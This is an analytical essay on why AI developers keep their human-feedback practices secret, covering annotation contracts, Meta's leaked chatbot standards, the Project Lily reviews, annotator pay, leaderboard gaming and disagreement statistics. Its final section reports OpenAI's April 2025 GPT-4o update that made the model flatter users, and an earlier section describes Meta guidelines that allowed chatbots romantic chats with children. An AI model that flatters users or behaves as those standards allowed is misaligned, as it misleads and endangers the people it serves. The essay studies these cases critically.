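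A large rival that hires the same vendors would gain less from published guidelines than it might seem. Smaller developers that can't afford those vendors would gain more, and they would also benefit from a frank account of failures, which vendors have little reason to volunteer.

### Whether the loss outweighs the benefit

No developer seems to have published an estimate of what disclosure would cost it. Even a small loss can give a developer reason to keep its methods secret, because so little of the benefit of disclosure goes to the developer. Suppose, using invented figures, that publishing a set of guidelines would cost a company $5 million in lost advantage, earn it $1 million in goodwill and be worth $20 million to researchers and users. The company would be $4 million better off keeping the guidelines private, even though publication would do more good than harm overall.

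This makes the third premise the easiest to defend on business grounds. It also limits what the premise can justify, since a company's reason for secrecy is not automatically a reason for the public to accept it. What a developer gains or loses by publishing also depends on what its rivals do. Publishing its guidelines gives them useful information, and it gets the same in return only if they publish theirs too.

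### What contracts forbid

Even a developer that wants to share the data it buys may be unable to, because vendors' default contract terms often prohibit open release. Lambert warns that this ban can be in the fine print. His team at Hugging Face bought data intending to share them, but he recalls in Interconnects' *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research* that legal discussions delayed or stopped several planned releases.

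Vendors have reason to insist on secrecy because they can resell a dataset at almost no cost, unless a customer has already given it away. Secrecy in this case protects the vendor's business as much as the developer's.

Lambert also claims that the team behind Llama 2 wanted to share its training data, but the lawyers refused. He didn't work at Meta, and he doesn't explain whether a supplier's terms prohibited the release or the lawyers were protecting Meta's own interests.

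Confidentiality agreements also bind the annotators, who might otherwise disclose what the companies do not. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than two dozen annotators for *AI Is a Lot of Work*, a 2023 article in New York magazine and The Verge. He found that companies often warned them not to discuss their jobs even with friends. Many could not have revealed much anyway, because projects had code names and the work was so finely divided that they did not know whose model they were training. These agreements help explain why so little becomes public, but they do not prevent a developer from publishing its own guidelines.

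### What a developer may not know

A developer can't publish facts it never received. A vendor may recruit through a subsidiary or another contractor and send the developer a file of judgements with little information about the people who made them. Lambert's team bought data without fully knowing the annotators' pay and working conditions. As a partial safeguard, the team asked for annotators in the United States, at a higher price.

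This ignorance is partly a choice, because a developer can make reporting a condition of its contract with the vendor. Anthropic says it uses only platforms that share its standards on fair pay, which implies that it has asked at least some questions. A developer also almost certainly knows the guidelines, which it negotiates with the vendor, and what its own engineers do with the data. The table separates what a developer would probably know from what a vendor's contract could stop it publishing. Contracts between vendors and the big chatbot developers are rarely public, so the entries are inferences from how these projects work, except for the default ban on releasing data.

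| Information | Would the developer know it? | Could a vendor's contract bar publication? |
|---|---|---|
| The comparisons | Yes | Yes, and the default terms often do |
| Annotation guidelines | Yes | Possibly, especially if the vendor helped write them |
| Annotators' pay and location | Perhaps only in part | Possibly |
| Agreement rate | Yes, if several people judged the same items | Only under a broad confidentiality clause |
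| Aggregation rule | Yes, if its own engineers combine the judgements | Unlikely |

The aggregation rule is the clearest case of a developer choosing not to disclose. The developer might have a respectable reason for withholding it, but the reason would have to be its own, because publishing the rule would reveal no annotator's identity and none of the vendor's data.

### Room to negotiate

Contract terms are negotiable, and the biggest developers have strong bargaining power. Vendors already favour such customers and, according to Lambert, often discount the first batches to win their business. Google spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, or 17 per cent of Scale's revenue that year. A customer of that size could presumably have asked for permission to publish its guidelines. If vendors will sell exclusivity at several times the usual price, they may well sell the right to publish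 too.

Scale itself has supplied annotators for projects whose guidelines became at least partly public, including OpenAI's in 2022 and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. Hugging Face's difficulties show that a smaller buyer can struggle to get contract terms that allow publication, or can realize too late that it needs them. A company that buys human data regularly, however, has repeated chances to ask for those terms.

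Lambert thinks that bringing data collection in-house would ease the legal problem but take considerable time and money. After the Meta deal, Mercor's chief executive told Reuters that many AI companies wanted to hire their own annotators to keep their data secure. A company that did so for that reason would no longer need a vendor's permission to publish, but it would still want to keep its data secret.

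Differences between companies cast further doubt on the idea that secrecy is unavoidable. NVIDIA has published far more about its annotators than OpenAI or Google now does, though as a chipmaker it has less to lose from disclosure. A company's own past is a better comparison, and OpenAI and Meta both disclosed more about human feedback when chatbots were a smaller business. This fits the commercial explanation well, but it also shows that both companies were once able to describe their annotators publicly.

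### Guidelines for retired models

If fear of competition were the main reason for secrecy, developers should have less to hide as their methods age. Vendors' products lose value quickly. ChinaTalk describes vendors hurrying to sell an environment to as many customers as possible, because a newer AI model may soon produce the same training material more cheaply. Preference data also become less useful as the model being trained changes.

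The guidelines for a chatbot that its developer withdrew years ago should therefore be among the least risky things to publish, but developers seldom publish them. According to Lambert, OpenAI's instructions from 2022 remain a popular example for people learning to write their own. OpenAI released them while the model was still new, and went on to launch ChatGPT later that year. Other developers did benefit, however. Lambert's team at Hugging Face was one of those that set out to build datasets like OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

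A developer could reply that guidelines stay in use after the models they were written for are replaced. Staff probably revise old guidelines more often than they write new ones from scratch, so the 2023 guidelines may contain rules that annotators still follow. A series of old versions might reveal even more, because a rival could see which instructions failed and what replaced them. This worry is reasonable for particular passages, though outsiders can't check it, and the developer could remove those passages and publish the rest. The worry should also fade as the work changes. By 2025, vendors were increasingly supplying people with doctorates and nursing degrees for tasks that earlier annotators were never given.

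Developers also withhold information that competition gives them no reason to keep secret. For example, they rarely publish how often people agreed when they compared a retired chatbot's answers in 2023, although that rate would give a rival no instructions to copy.

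## Legal, political and reputational risk as reasons for secrecy

A plaintiff's lawyer might be interested in an annotator agreement rate even if it is useless to a rival. Publishing annotation guidelines is riskier, because their writers have to balance competing aims, such as letting a chatbot talk freely and keeping it from embarrassing the company, and the guidelines show where they compromised. Once the guidelines are public, a senator, reporter or lawyer can quote a single line, and the company has to defend it out of context.

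No developer seems to have given legal, political or reputational risk as its reason for secrecy. OpenAI's GPT-4 report cited competition and safety. The claim that developers keep guidelines private for fear of lawsuits or scandal is therefore an inference, based mainly on what happened to companies whose documents became public.

### Meta's chatbot standards

In August 2025, Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. It defined what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour when building and training the company's chatbots, so it was part behaviour policy and part annotation guidelines. The document recorded approval by Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, according to the Reuters report as published in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats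 with kids, report shows*.

The most damaging passages permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Other passages made exceptions to general prohibitions. Meta banned hate speech, but a chatbot could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could also falsely claim that a living member of the British royal family had a disease, as long as it added that the claim was untrue.

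The document included a caveat that its standards did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers. This distinction is normal in guidelines for annotators, who need to know which answers break the rules as well as which are best. Showing where the limit lies means describing answers that only just pass. But the caveat did not help Meta defend the passages on children, because hardly anyone outside the company thought those answers should pass at all.

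Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters sent questions, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman Andy Stone called them erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, although three departments had approved them. Stone also said that Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged. The company did not comment on the examples about race and the royal family, and it declined to provide the updated document.

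The next day, Hawley (2025), the Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee on crime, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to announce an investigation. He demanded every draft, marked-up copy and final version of the standards, along with the guidelines for evaluators. He also demanded documents showing who had decided to revise the standards, when and why, and told Meta to preserve its emails, chat messages and task trackers. Meta declined to comment on the letter (Dawn, 2025).

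Hawley, who was hostile from the start, was in effect demanding process disclosure within five weeks. A company that keeps careful records of its internal disputes would have far more to hand over than one that settles them in conversation.

Democrats objected too. Senator Markey, who had warned Meta about chatbots and minors two years earlier, quoted the standards and named the departments that had approved them. Meta's refusal to release the new version gave its critics a second complaint. Senator Schatz's office (2025) wrote in a letter that it was unclear what the revisions entailed, or whether they covered violent and false content for children.

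Later that month, 44 state attorneys general cited Meta's document in a letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Apple, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025). The letter also cited allegations about other chatbots, so Meta's standards were not the only grounds for it. Still, such a letter shows developers that one company's guidelines can bring scrutiny on other companies.

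Meta later acknowledged that its earlier guidelines had been inadequate and announced interim restrictions on conversations with teenagers (The Decoder, 2025). The leak seems to have led to changes that internal review had not. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought it understandable that Meta had kept the document confidential, but found the secrecy frustrating because such documents are some of the best available evidence of how a chatbot can be expected to behave.

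### What a court can obtain

A company can refuse to give a reporter a document, but it has much less choice in a lawsuit. New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta over the safety of children on its platforms and obtained internal emails and messages through discovery, the stage when each side must hand over relevant documents. A filing that became public in January 2026 quoted messages about Meta's chatbots.

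Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026) reports that in January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy wrote that a product letting adults create romantic characters under 18 was neither advisable nor defensible. The global head of safety agreed. According to the summary of a meeting that February, Zuckerberg wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed". In March, an employee wrote that colleagues had pushed hard for parental controls but the leaders of the AI group had refused, and attributed the decision to Zuckerberg.

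Stone accused the state of cherry-picking. He pointed out that, according to the same documents, Zuckerberg believed that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users and that adults should not be able to create underage characters for romance. The filing contained no messages by Zuckerberg himself, only other people's accounts of his position.

These messages show who objected, who overruled them and on what grounds, which published accounts of training usually leave out. For a company facing a lawsuit, a record of dissent can be worse than a bad rule, because a written objection is evidence that the company went ahead after somebody had seen the danger, which makes the rule harder to explain as an oversight.

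In March 2026, a jury in the case found that Meta had knowingly engaged in an unfair or deceptive practice. It counted 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, for a total of $375 million. The state argued that Meta had acknowledged problems with sexual exploitation in internal documents but failed to introduce basic protections, according to TechCentral's *Jury finds Meta enabled child exploitation*. Meta said it would appeal. The verdict concerned Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, not the chatbot standards, so it doesn't show how a jury would judge annotation guidelines. The state had asked for more than $2 billion, and Meta's shares rose slightly after the verdict.

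The case complicates the legal argument for secrecy. If prosecutors can obtain guidelines and messages, refusing to publish them protects a company only until someone sues. Secrecy may still make a lawsuit less likely, since lawyers need grounds to bring one. But a company that mainly fears discovery has more reason to avoid writing things down than to avoid publishing them. Writing less down would be worse for everyone, including annotators, who need clear instructions.

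### Project Lily

The second leak was milder. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, published by the technology site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. He drew on leaked internal documents and real prompts.

International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* reports that the contractors summarise what a user was trying to do, then criticise several versions of the reply and rate them from one to seven. OpenAI wants less flattery, fewer emojis and more restrained language. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* adds that ChatGPT may say it found information but may not claim personal experience. Telling our nervous speaker "I know what that's like" would break this rule. The contractors flag obvious factual mistakes but don't otherwise grade accuracy.

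One reviewer told 404 Media that the guidelines kept changing and were often self-contradictory. This is one person's opinion, and it's hard to assess without seeing successive versions of the guidelines. Ouyang and colleagues also revised theirs mid-project. Frequent changes could mean that OpenAI's staff are careless, or that they are correcting mistakes as annotators find them. Contradictions are more worrying, because two annotators who follow different halves of a contradictory rule will disagree for reasons unrelated to their preferences, and the reward model can't distinguish such disagreements from real differences in preference.

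OpenAI's response dealt mostly with privacy. It said it tries to remove personal information before reviewers see a conversation, but acknowledged that some gets through. OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it had told users that people might read their chats, but after the story ran it pointed to a help page (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). Anthropic confirmed that it also has people review chats from users who have switched on the relevant setting. Google's Gemini already carried a notice that people review some saved chats.

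By early October 2026 the story was barely three weeks old, too recent to know how regulators or courts might respond. The first coverage focused on users who didn't know that strangers could read their conversations, with only a sentence or two on the contradictory guidelines.

Little in the reported guidelines looks scandalous. OpenAI had publicly admitted in 2025 that GPT-4o flattered people, and its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. It could probably have published these targets, and said prominently that contractors rate real conversations, with only modest harm to its reputation. It also had some warning, because contractors had described reading users' chats with Meta's AI a year earlier. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it intentionally limited the personal information they saw.

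### What annotators are paid

Disclosing who the annotators are invites questions about how a company treats them. In the best-known case, TIME reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI through a vendor called Sama. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. OpenAI confirmed that the workers had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic text. This was not preference training, since the workers were not comparing answers, but few readers would have cared about the distinction.

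Annotators' pay now varies widely. The reviewer on Project Lily earned more than $50 an hour, and The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* (in Russian) reports that Mercor organised the work through a recruiter called Crossing Hurdles. The Communications Workers of America, a union, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for their 2025 report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour, and a quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. A union's survey is more likely to reach people with grievances, and 160 responses can't establish what the typical annotator earns. But the results suggest that a developer can't avoid the subject of low pay simply by asking for American annotators, as Lambert's team did.

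Lawsuits against vendors give companies a more specific reason to be careful. In California, workers sued Scale AI in December 2024 and Surge AI in May 2025, alleging that the companies had misclassified them as independent contractors and so underpaid them. Another group sued Scale in January 2025, alleging psychological harm from disturbing material. These complaints are allegations, not findings.

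Guidelines could be evidence in the classification cases. California law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company can show, among other things, that the worker is free from its control. Long, detailed instructions, entry tests and reviewers who correct the results all look like control. A vendor might therefore want to keep these details private, and a developer might worry about being drawn into the case as a joint employer. This is an inference from the law, and neither vendors nor developers have given it as a reason. It would also be a better reason for withholding guidelines than for withholding pay rates, which the workers already know and can reveal in court.

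### Rules on contested subjects

Annotators may have to choose between an answer that uses "illegal immigrants" and one that uses "undocumented immigrants". If the guidelines favor either term, a critic can quote that preference as proof of bias. If the guidelines don't mention the issue, a different critic can object that the company let its annotators' politics decide. The developer has no neutral option that is safe to publish, although some options are much easier to defend than others.

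The Decoder saw the permissive passages in Meta's standards as part of the same political shift as the company's decision to hire a right-wing activist to address complaints about "woke AI". If Meta had instead told annotators to reject any paragraph on race and intelligence, the people making those complaints could have quoted that rule against the company.

In the United States, this exposure now comes partly through federal contracts. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires the language models agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the director of the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, set out how agencies should apply the order.

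Agencies must ask vendors for four things: an acceptable use policy, summary documents such as model cards, resources for users, and a way to report answers that break the rules. The summary documents often include an outline of training, so a typical system card would probably be enough. An agency that decides it needs more may ask what the developer did during and after initial training that affects how factual the answers are. It may also ask for the standing instructions given to the model, the results of bias tests, and details of any training or development outside the United States, including the country.

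Federal agencies can therefore ask for post-training information, but they don't have to, and anything they obtain goes to them, not the public. The guidance never mentions annotators, their guidelines, their agreement rate or the aggregation rule. The question about foreign development might cover annotation in Kenya or the Philippines, though Vought doesn't say so. He also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to disclose sensitive technical data, such as model weights. A developer could try to argue that its annotation guidelines are also sensitive technical data.

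The consequences are serious enough to affect what companies write. Agencies should make the requirements a condition of payment, and they can end the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. The Department of Energy (2026) has since told its contracting staff to include the principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models.

One clause in the order gives developers reasons for both secrecy and openness. It prohibits them from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers, unless a user prompts those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user". A guideline on a contested subject could be a critic's best evidence of intention, which is a reason to keep it private. But making the judgments accessible could give a developer a defence under the second exception. It is unclear how far publishing the guidelines would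 satisfy that exception.

Political risk can't fully explain why developers publish so little about how they collect human feedback, because they publish behaviour policies on contested subjects, and critics can quote those too. Instructions to annotators are probably riskier to publish because they are more detailed. A company can write a general principle about fairness with its critics in mind, but annotators need worked examples, which are easier to quote out of context.

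### The image of a self-sufficient machine

Some critics also suspect that a company selling a machine that thinks for itself would rather not draw attention to the hundreds of people who correct its behavior. Cox wrote that his findings dispel the misconception that models improve only through scraped text, talented engineers or more powerful technology, and that contractors also play an important and overlooked part. Tom's Hardware went further and contrasted Project Lily with the image AI companies try to cultivate.

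The inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Neither article cites a company document or employee giving this as a reason for secrecy. The system cards for GPT-5 and Claude 4 both acknowledge the labour, and a company anxious to hide these workers would presumably not mention them at all. The theory better explains why the mentions are so brief, but competition, contracts and lack of interest could explain that too. It also can't explain why OpenAI withheld the size of GPT-4 and the hardware it used, since a huge machine would only have improved the image.

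### Whether secrecy makes the damage worse

Executives at other companies could conclude from Meta's experience that candid documents are dangerous and should be kept secret. They could also conclude that Meta would have done better to publish its standards, because someone preparing them for release would probably have removed the passages on children before any reporter saw them. Removing them was evidently not difficult, since Meta did so soon after an outsider asked about them.

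Which lesson is right depends on how likely a leak is and how much worse it would be than voluntary publication. Suppose that publishing a set of guidelines would cost a company $10 million in criticism and a leak would cost $30 million (both figures are invented). If there are no other costs, secrecy is cheaper on average as long as the chance of a leak is below one in three. That chance depends heavily on how many people have the document. If 500 contractors have it and each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 39 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent if only ten engineers have it.

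Nobody outside these companies knows how often disclosed guidelines cause a scandal, and the public cases are a poor guide because embarrassing documents are much more likely to become news. According to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, the two reporters won for work that revealed Meta's willingness to expose users to scams and AI manipulation. Other guidelines may leak fairly often and attract little attention, in which case Meta's experience exaggerates the danger of disclosure. OpenAI's 2022 excerpt caused no comparable scandal, but it was short, technical and published before most people had heard of chatbots.

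After the first leak caused a scandal, Business Insider obtained later Meta guidelines that told contractors how the company's chatbot should handle child sexual exploitation. Fox News described these as a rare look at how Meta was training its chatbot to reject harmful requests. The stricter rules were received more favorably, even though Meta was already under investigation. This comparison can't separate the effect of better rules from that of public attention, but it suggests that reporters respond to the content of guidelines as well as their secrecy.

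The argument that companies should publish what may leak anyway is strongest for guidelines, because hundreds of contractors have to read them. It is much weaker for agreement rates and aggregation rules, which a few engineers can keep secret, so a company worried only about leaks would have little reason to publish those.

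## Why benchmark scores are published and disagreements are not

Developers usually publish a table of benchmark scores when they launch a new model. They do not publish a similar table of how often annotators disagreed, and none of them seems to have explained why. Judging from what developers and academic researchers choose to report, part of the reason, apart from any secrecy, may be that few people know how to use information about disagreement, whereas benchmark scores are familiar.

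A reader who knows almost nothing about two companies can still see that a score of 62 per cent on a standard test beats a score of 58. The score fits in a headline, and outsiders can often rerun the test. An account of how a company settled an argument about tact takes pages and makes little sense without the company's guidelines. It is also hard to compare with a rival's account, which would describe a different argument about different prompts.

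Agreement rates are percentages, like benchmark scores, but they are hard to compare because they depend on the prompts, the rating scale, whether annotators may declare a tie, and how the developer chose its annotators. A developer could raise its rate by dropping hard prompts or hiring people who think alike, without improving the chatbot. A low rate looks like careless work even when the questions were hard.

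### The same score from two different evaluations

Suppose ten people each compare models X and Y on the same 100 prompts. In a unanimous evaluation, all ten prefer X on 60 prompts and Y on the other 40. In a split evaluation, six people prefer X and four prefer Y on every prompt.

| | Unanimous evaluation | Split evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for X | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
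| Prompts on which a majority preferred X | 60 of 100 (60%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |
| How often two raters agreed | 100% | 47% |

(Ten people form 45 pairs, and a 6–4 split leaves 21 of them in agreement. The result is lower than the 52 per cent for a large group because nobody can be paired with themselves.)

A company that counts votes will report 60 per cent in both cases, while one that counts the majority on each prompt will report 60 per cent in the first case and 100 per cent in the split evaluation. After the split evaluation, a company's marketing staff could truthfully claim either that X won 60 per cent of the votes or that raters preferred X on every prompt.

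After the unanimous evaluation, X's engineers should find out what the 40 prompts X lost have in common, since everyone thought Y did better on them. No prompt stands out in the split evaluation, and a change that wins over the four dissenters may lose some of the six supporters.

Even the split on each prompt doesn't show whether the same people dissented each time. The same four people may have preferred Y all 100 times, in which case X suits most customers and reliably disappoints the rest. Or the dissenters may have changed from prompt to prompt, with each person preferring Y on 40 prompts. Readers need a record of who cast each vote to tell these cases apart.

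The difference also affects how much to trust the 60 per cent figure. If all 1,000 votes were independent, the usual 95 per cent margin of error would be about 3 points either way. In the unanimous evaluation, the ten raters always agree, so their votes amount to 100 separate observations and the margin is about 10 points. If the same four people always dissent, the votes amount to only ten observations, one per person, and the margin is about 30 points.

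Votes also don't record how much the choice mattered. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a judge who always values one type of answer at 1. The judge values a second type at 10 on 40 per cent of occasions, but overlooks its merits on the rest and values it at 0. The first type wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, even though the judge values the second at 4 on average.

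When ten people judge each prompt, a developer could publish the number of prompts at each split, from 10–0 to 0–10. Those eleven figures would show whether the judges were unanimous or divided. But a developer can publish such figures only if it has paid several people to judge the same prompts. OpenAI bought a single label for most of its comparisons in 2022, so it had no disagreement to report on those. Some developers may publish nothing about disagreement because they never collected the data.

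### What academic papers leave out

Most university researchers have no product to protect and face no demands from senators for their drafts, so their disclosure habits are a useful comparison. In *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2019) examined papers that trained programs to classify tweets, and recorded what each paper disclosed about the people who had labelled the data. Each week, five students read the same papers independently, then met to talk through their disagreements.

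Geiger and colleagues found that papers varied widely in how much they reported about labelling. Some introduced a new dataset without stating who had labelled it, and for some of the team's questions "no information" was one of the most common answers. Most of the papers were preprints, many of which had not passed peer review, so their reporting may have been worse than in the field as a whole. The team connects the omissions to machine learning courses and major textbooks, which tend to start from a clean, finished dataset and concentrate on what to do with it. In 2021, Sambasivan and colleagues studied the low status of data work in a paper whose title is the remark "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work".

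Those studies predate ChatGPT. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger audit, covering 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 language technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. Reporting improved but remained uneven. Papers frequently stated how annotators were recruited, what expertise they had and how much they labelled. They often left out annotators' training and pay, how often annotators agreed and how disagreements were resolved. These gaps were especially common in model evaluation studies, which produce scores.

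The audit used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the details, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues checked its accuracy against 41 papers that people had coded by hand. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The model reached 0.606 against the human coders' final labels. The coders reached 0.585 with one another, so even deciding what a paper reports evidently takes judgement. The team had started with 61 papers but dropped 20 because coders found them too complicated or couldn't settle how many tasks they contained, so the remaining 41 probably look tidier than the field as a whole.

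Settling disagreements carefully is expensive. Hand-coding 72 tasks cost about €6,300 in staff time, or nearly €90 a task. Researchers often don't say in their papers whether anyone carefully settled disagreements, though it would take only a sentence.

Many of the developers' staff learned to write papers in this academic culture, so developers would probably say little about disagreement even without commercial or legal worries. But habit can't explain why OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta later left agreement figures out of their system cards, because their researchers were already used to reporting them in papers up to 2023.

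### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

On some questions, the disagreement is too large to leave out safely. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate chatbots' answers to invented messages about mental health, including suicidal thoughts, delusions and eating disorders. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages. The psychiatrists discussed the scales and practised together for 90 minutes, then each rated all 360 answers alone, without knowing which model wrote them. They scored eight qualities, including empathy and potential harm, on a five-point scale.

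The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. A common convention rates values below 0.40 as poor. Scores for the eight qualities ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The figure for all the ratings together was 0.269, so about 73 per cent of the variation came from the raters and from error. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised it to 0.525, which the same convention rates as only fair.

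Agreement was worst on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", meaning how clearly the chatbot acknowledged its limits. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Of the 170 answers that Expert A gave a 4, C gave 163 a 2. According to interviews, they differed because C wanted the chatbot to state outright that it was an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be providing therapy. Averaging A's 4 and C's 2 gives a 3, which neither of them thought the answer deserved.

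Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold incompatible clinical philosophies and that more discussion wouldn't reconcile them. That may be true of empathy or risk, but the dispute over disclaimers looks easier to resolve, because a single line in the guidelines could specify whether a chatbot must identify itself as an AI. The ratings would then become consistent, and readers could see which view the developer had chosen, though this wouldn't prove A or C right.

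The study is small, with three raters trained in the United States judging single replies, and the researchers call it an existence proof that needs replication. The paper is also inconsistent about what the harm ratings mean. In the description of the method, 5 is the best rating on every scale, but in the results, high ratings on the two harm scales mean more harm. Rater C gave the highest ratings on both harm scales, so C was either the most worried of the three about harm or the least. The agreement figures are the same either way, but the description of C as consistently strict depends on which reading is right. Readers can catch the problem only because the researchers published their scales and each rater's results.

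The researchers also claim that most major papers on preference training omit agreement statistics. They attribute this to Casper and colleagues' 2023 survey of the method's problems, but the survey's passage on disagreement cites three major papers, from OpenAI and Anthropic, that do report agreement rates, between 63 and 77 per cent. Casper and colleagues urge companies to report how consistent their raters are, which suggests they thought too few did, but that recommendation doesn't show that most papers omit these figures. The claim fits recent system cards well enough, but it needs better support as a finding about research papers.

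### Which scores reach the leaderboard

Companies don't publish all their benchmark scores, but the best-known AI ranking is public. It comes from Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023 where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula, which also links choices to scores in a reward model. On the site's chess-style scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 per cent of their comparisons. The ranking therefore summarises disagreements among millions of people, though most readers see only the order of the models.

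Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, audited the Arena using records of about two million comparisons covering 243 models. They found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the score of the version they chose. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4, 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from university labs.

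Every score is partly luck, so a company that tests repeatedly and keeps its best result tends to end up with a score that is too high. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model made by Cohere, where many of them work. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points. If errors of that size are independent, a company that entered the same model ten times should expect its best score to be about 17 points too high, or about 22 points with 27 entries.

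The paper's own estimate of the gain is harder to use. One passage gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing twenty. LMArena, which operates the Arena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these numbers came from an arbitrary assumption about how widely the versions' scores varied. It put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks towards zero as new users vote on the released model. It also pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped.

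The overlap shows that the gap between the copies could easily be chance. Singh and colleagues would agree, since they knew the copies were identical, but they object that a company could publish 1069 and withhold 1052. LMArena is right that new votes should gradually correct a lucky score, but the press may already have reported the early ranking by then.

The two sides disagree more deeply about versions that really differ. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. LMArena thinks a benchmark should help a company find its best version, while Singh and colleagues think companies end up tuning models to the Arena's voters. As evidence, they trained models on varying amounts of Arena data and found that the win rate on ArenaHard, a test in the Arena's style, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on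 other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses a model as the judge, so the result is weak evidence about human voters. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, a claim the audit didn't test.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges, and LMArena's standing depends on people trusting the leaderboard. LMArena denied favouring anyone, saying that any company could test as many versions as the system had room for, under a policy it had published in March 2024. But it promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes.

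Willison thought the Arena's first reply, a tweet, skipped the most interesting point, that the Arena is encouraging companies to game the system if they can submit dozens of models and quietly drop all but the best. He added that the hidden scores would help the public judge how well a company is doing. Someone who saw all 27 of Meta's results could tell whether the best one was typical or a fluke. An unpublished low score is also a kind of disagreement, because it comes from voters who liked the company's work less than the published score suggests.

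### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, is a rare public example of a company weighing good numbers against a recorded doubt. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. They included a new signal from users' thumbs ratings, better use of what the model remembered about a user, and fresher data. The ratings were reasonable to use, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but people also tend to reward replies that agree with them.

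OpenAI launched the update because its automated tests and a small user trial had gone well, even though some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model felt this one was slightly off. The testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for flattery, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

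The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the model was misbehaving, and late that night its staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then explained itself twice in four days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on 29 April, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It didn't mention its staff testers' doubts, the favourable results or its decision to launch regardless until the longer account on 2 May. A reader of the first post would therefore have blamed a technical misjudgement.

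The second account is unusually candid, but it contains almost none of the numbers behind the decision. OpenAI did not disclose how many testers took part, how many had doubts, how strongly trial users preferred the update, or how much weight the thumbs ratings had in training. Outsiders can't tell whether one tester in twenty had doubts or most did.

Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the testers. A post on Interconnects was more sympathetic to OpenAI. It estimated that the company had perhaps hundreds of signals to check before a release, and said that it is hard to work out what is wrong with a strange model and that "relying on qualitative judgments feels risky".

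We know about these testers' doubts only because the launch went badly. If testers feel something is slightly off before most launches, and most launches turn out fine, then ignoring them was a sensible policy that failed once, but if they rarely complain, it was reckless. OpenAI could find out by checking how often testers had raised doubts before earlier updates and how those updates turned out, but it hasn't published those figures.

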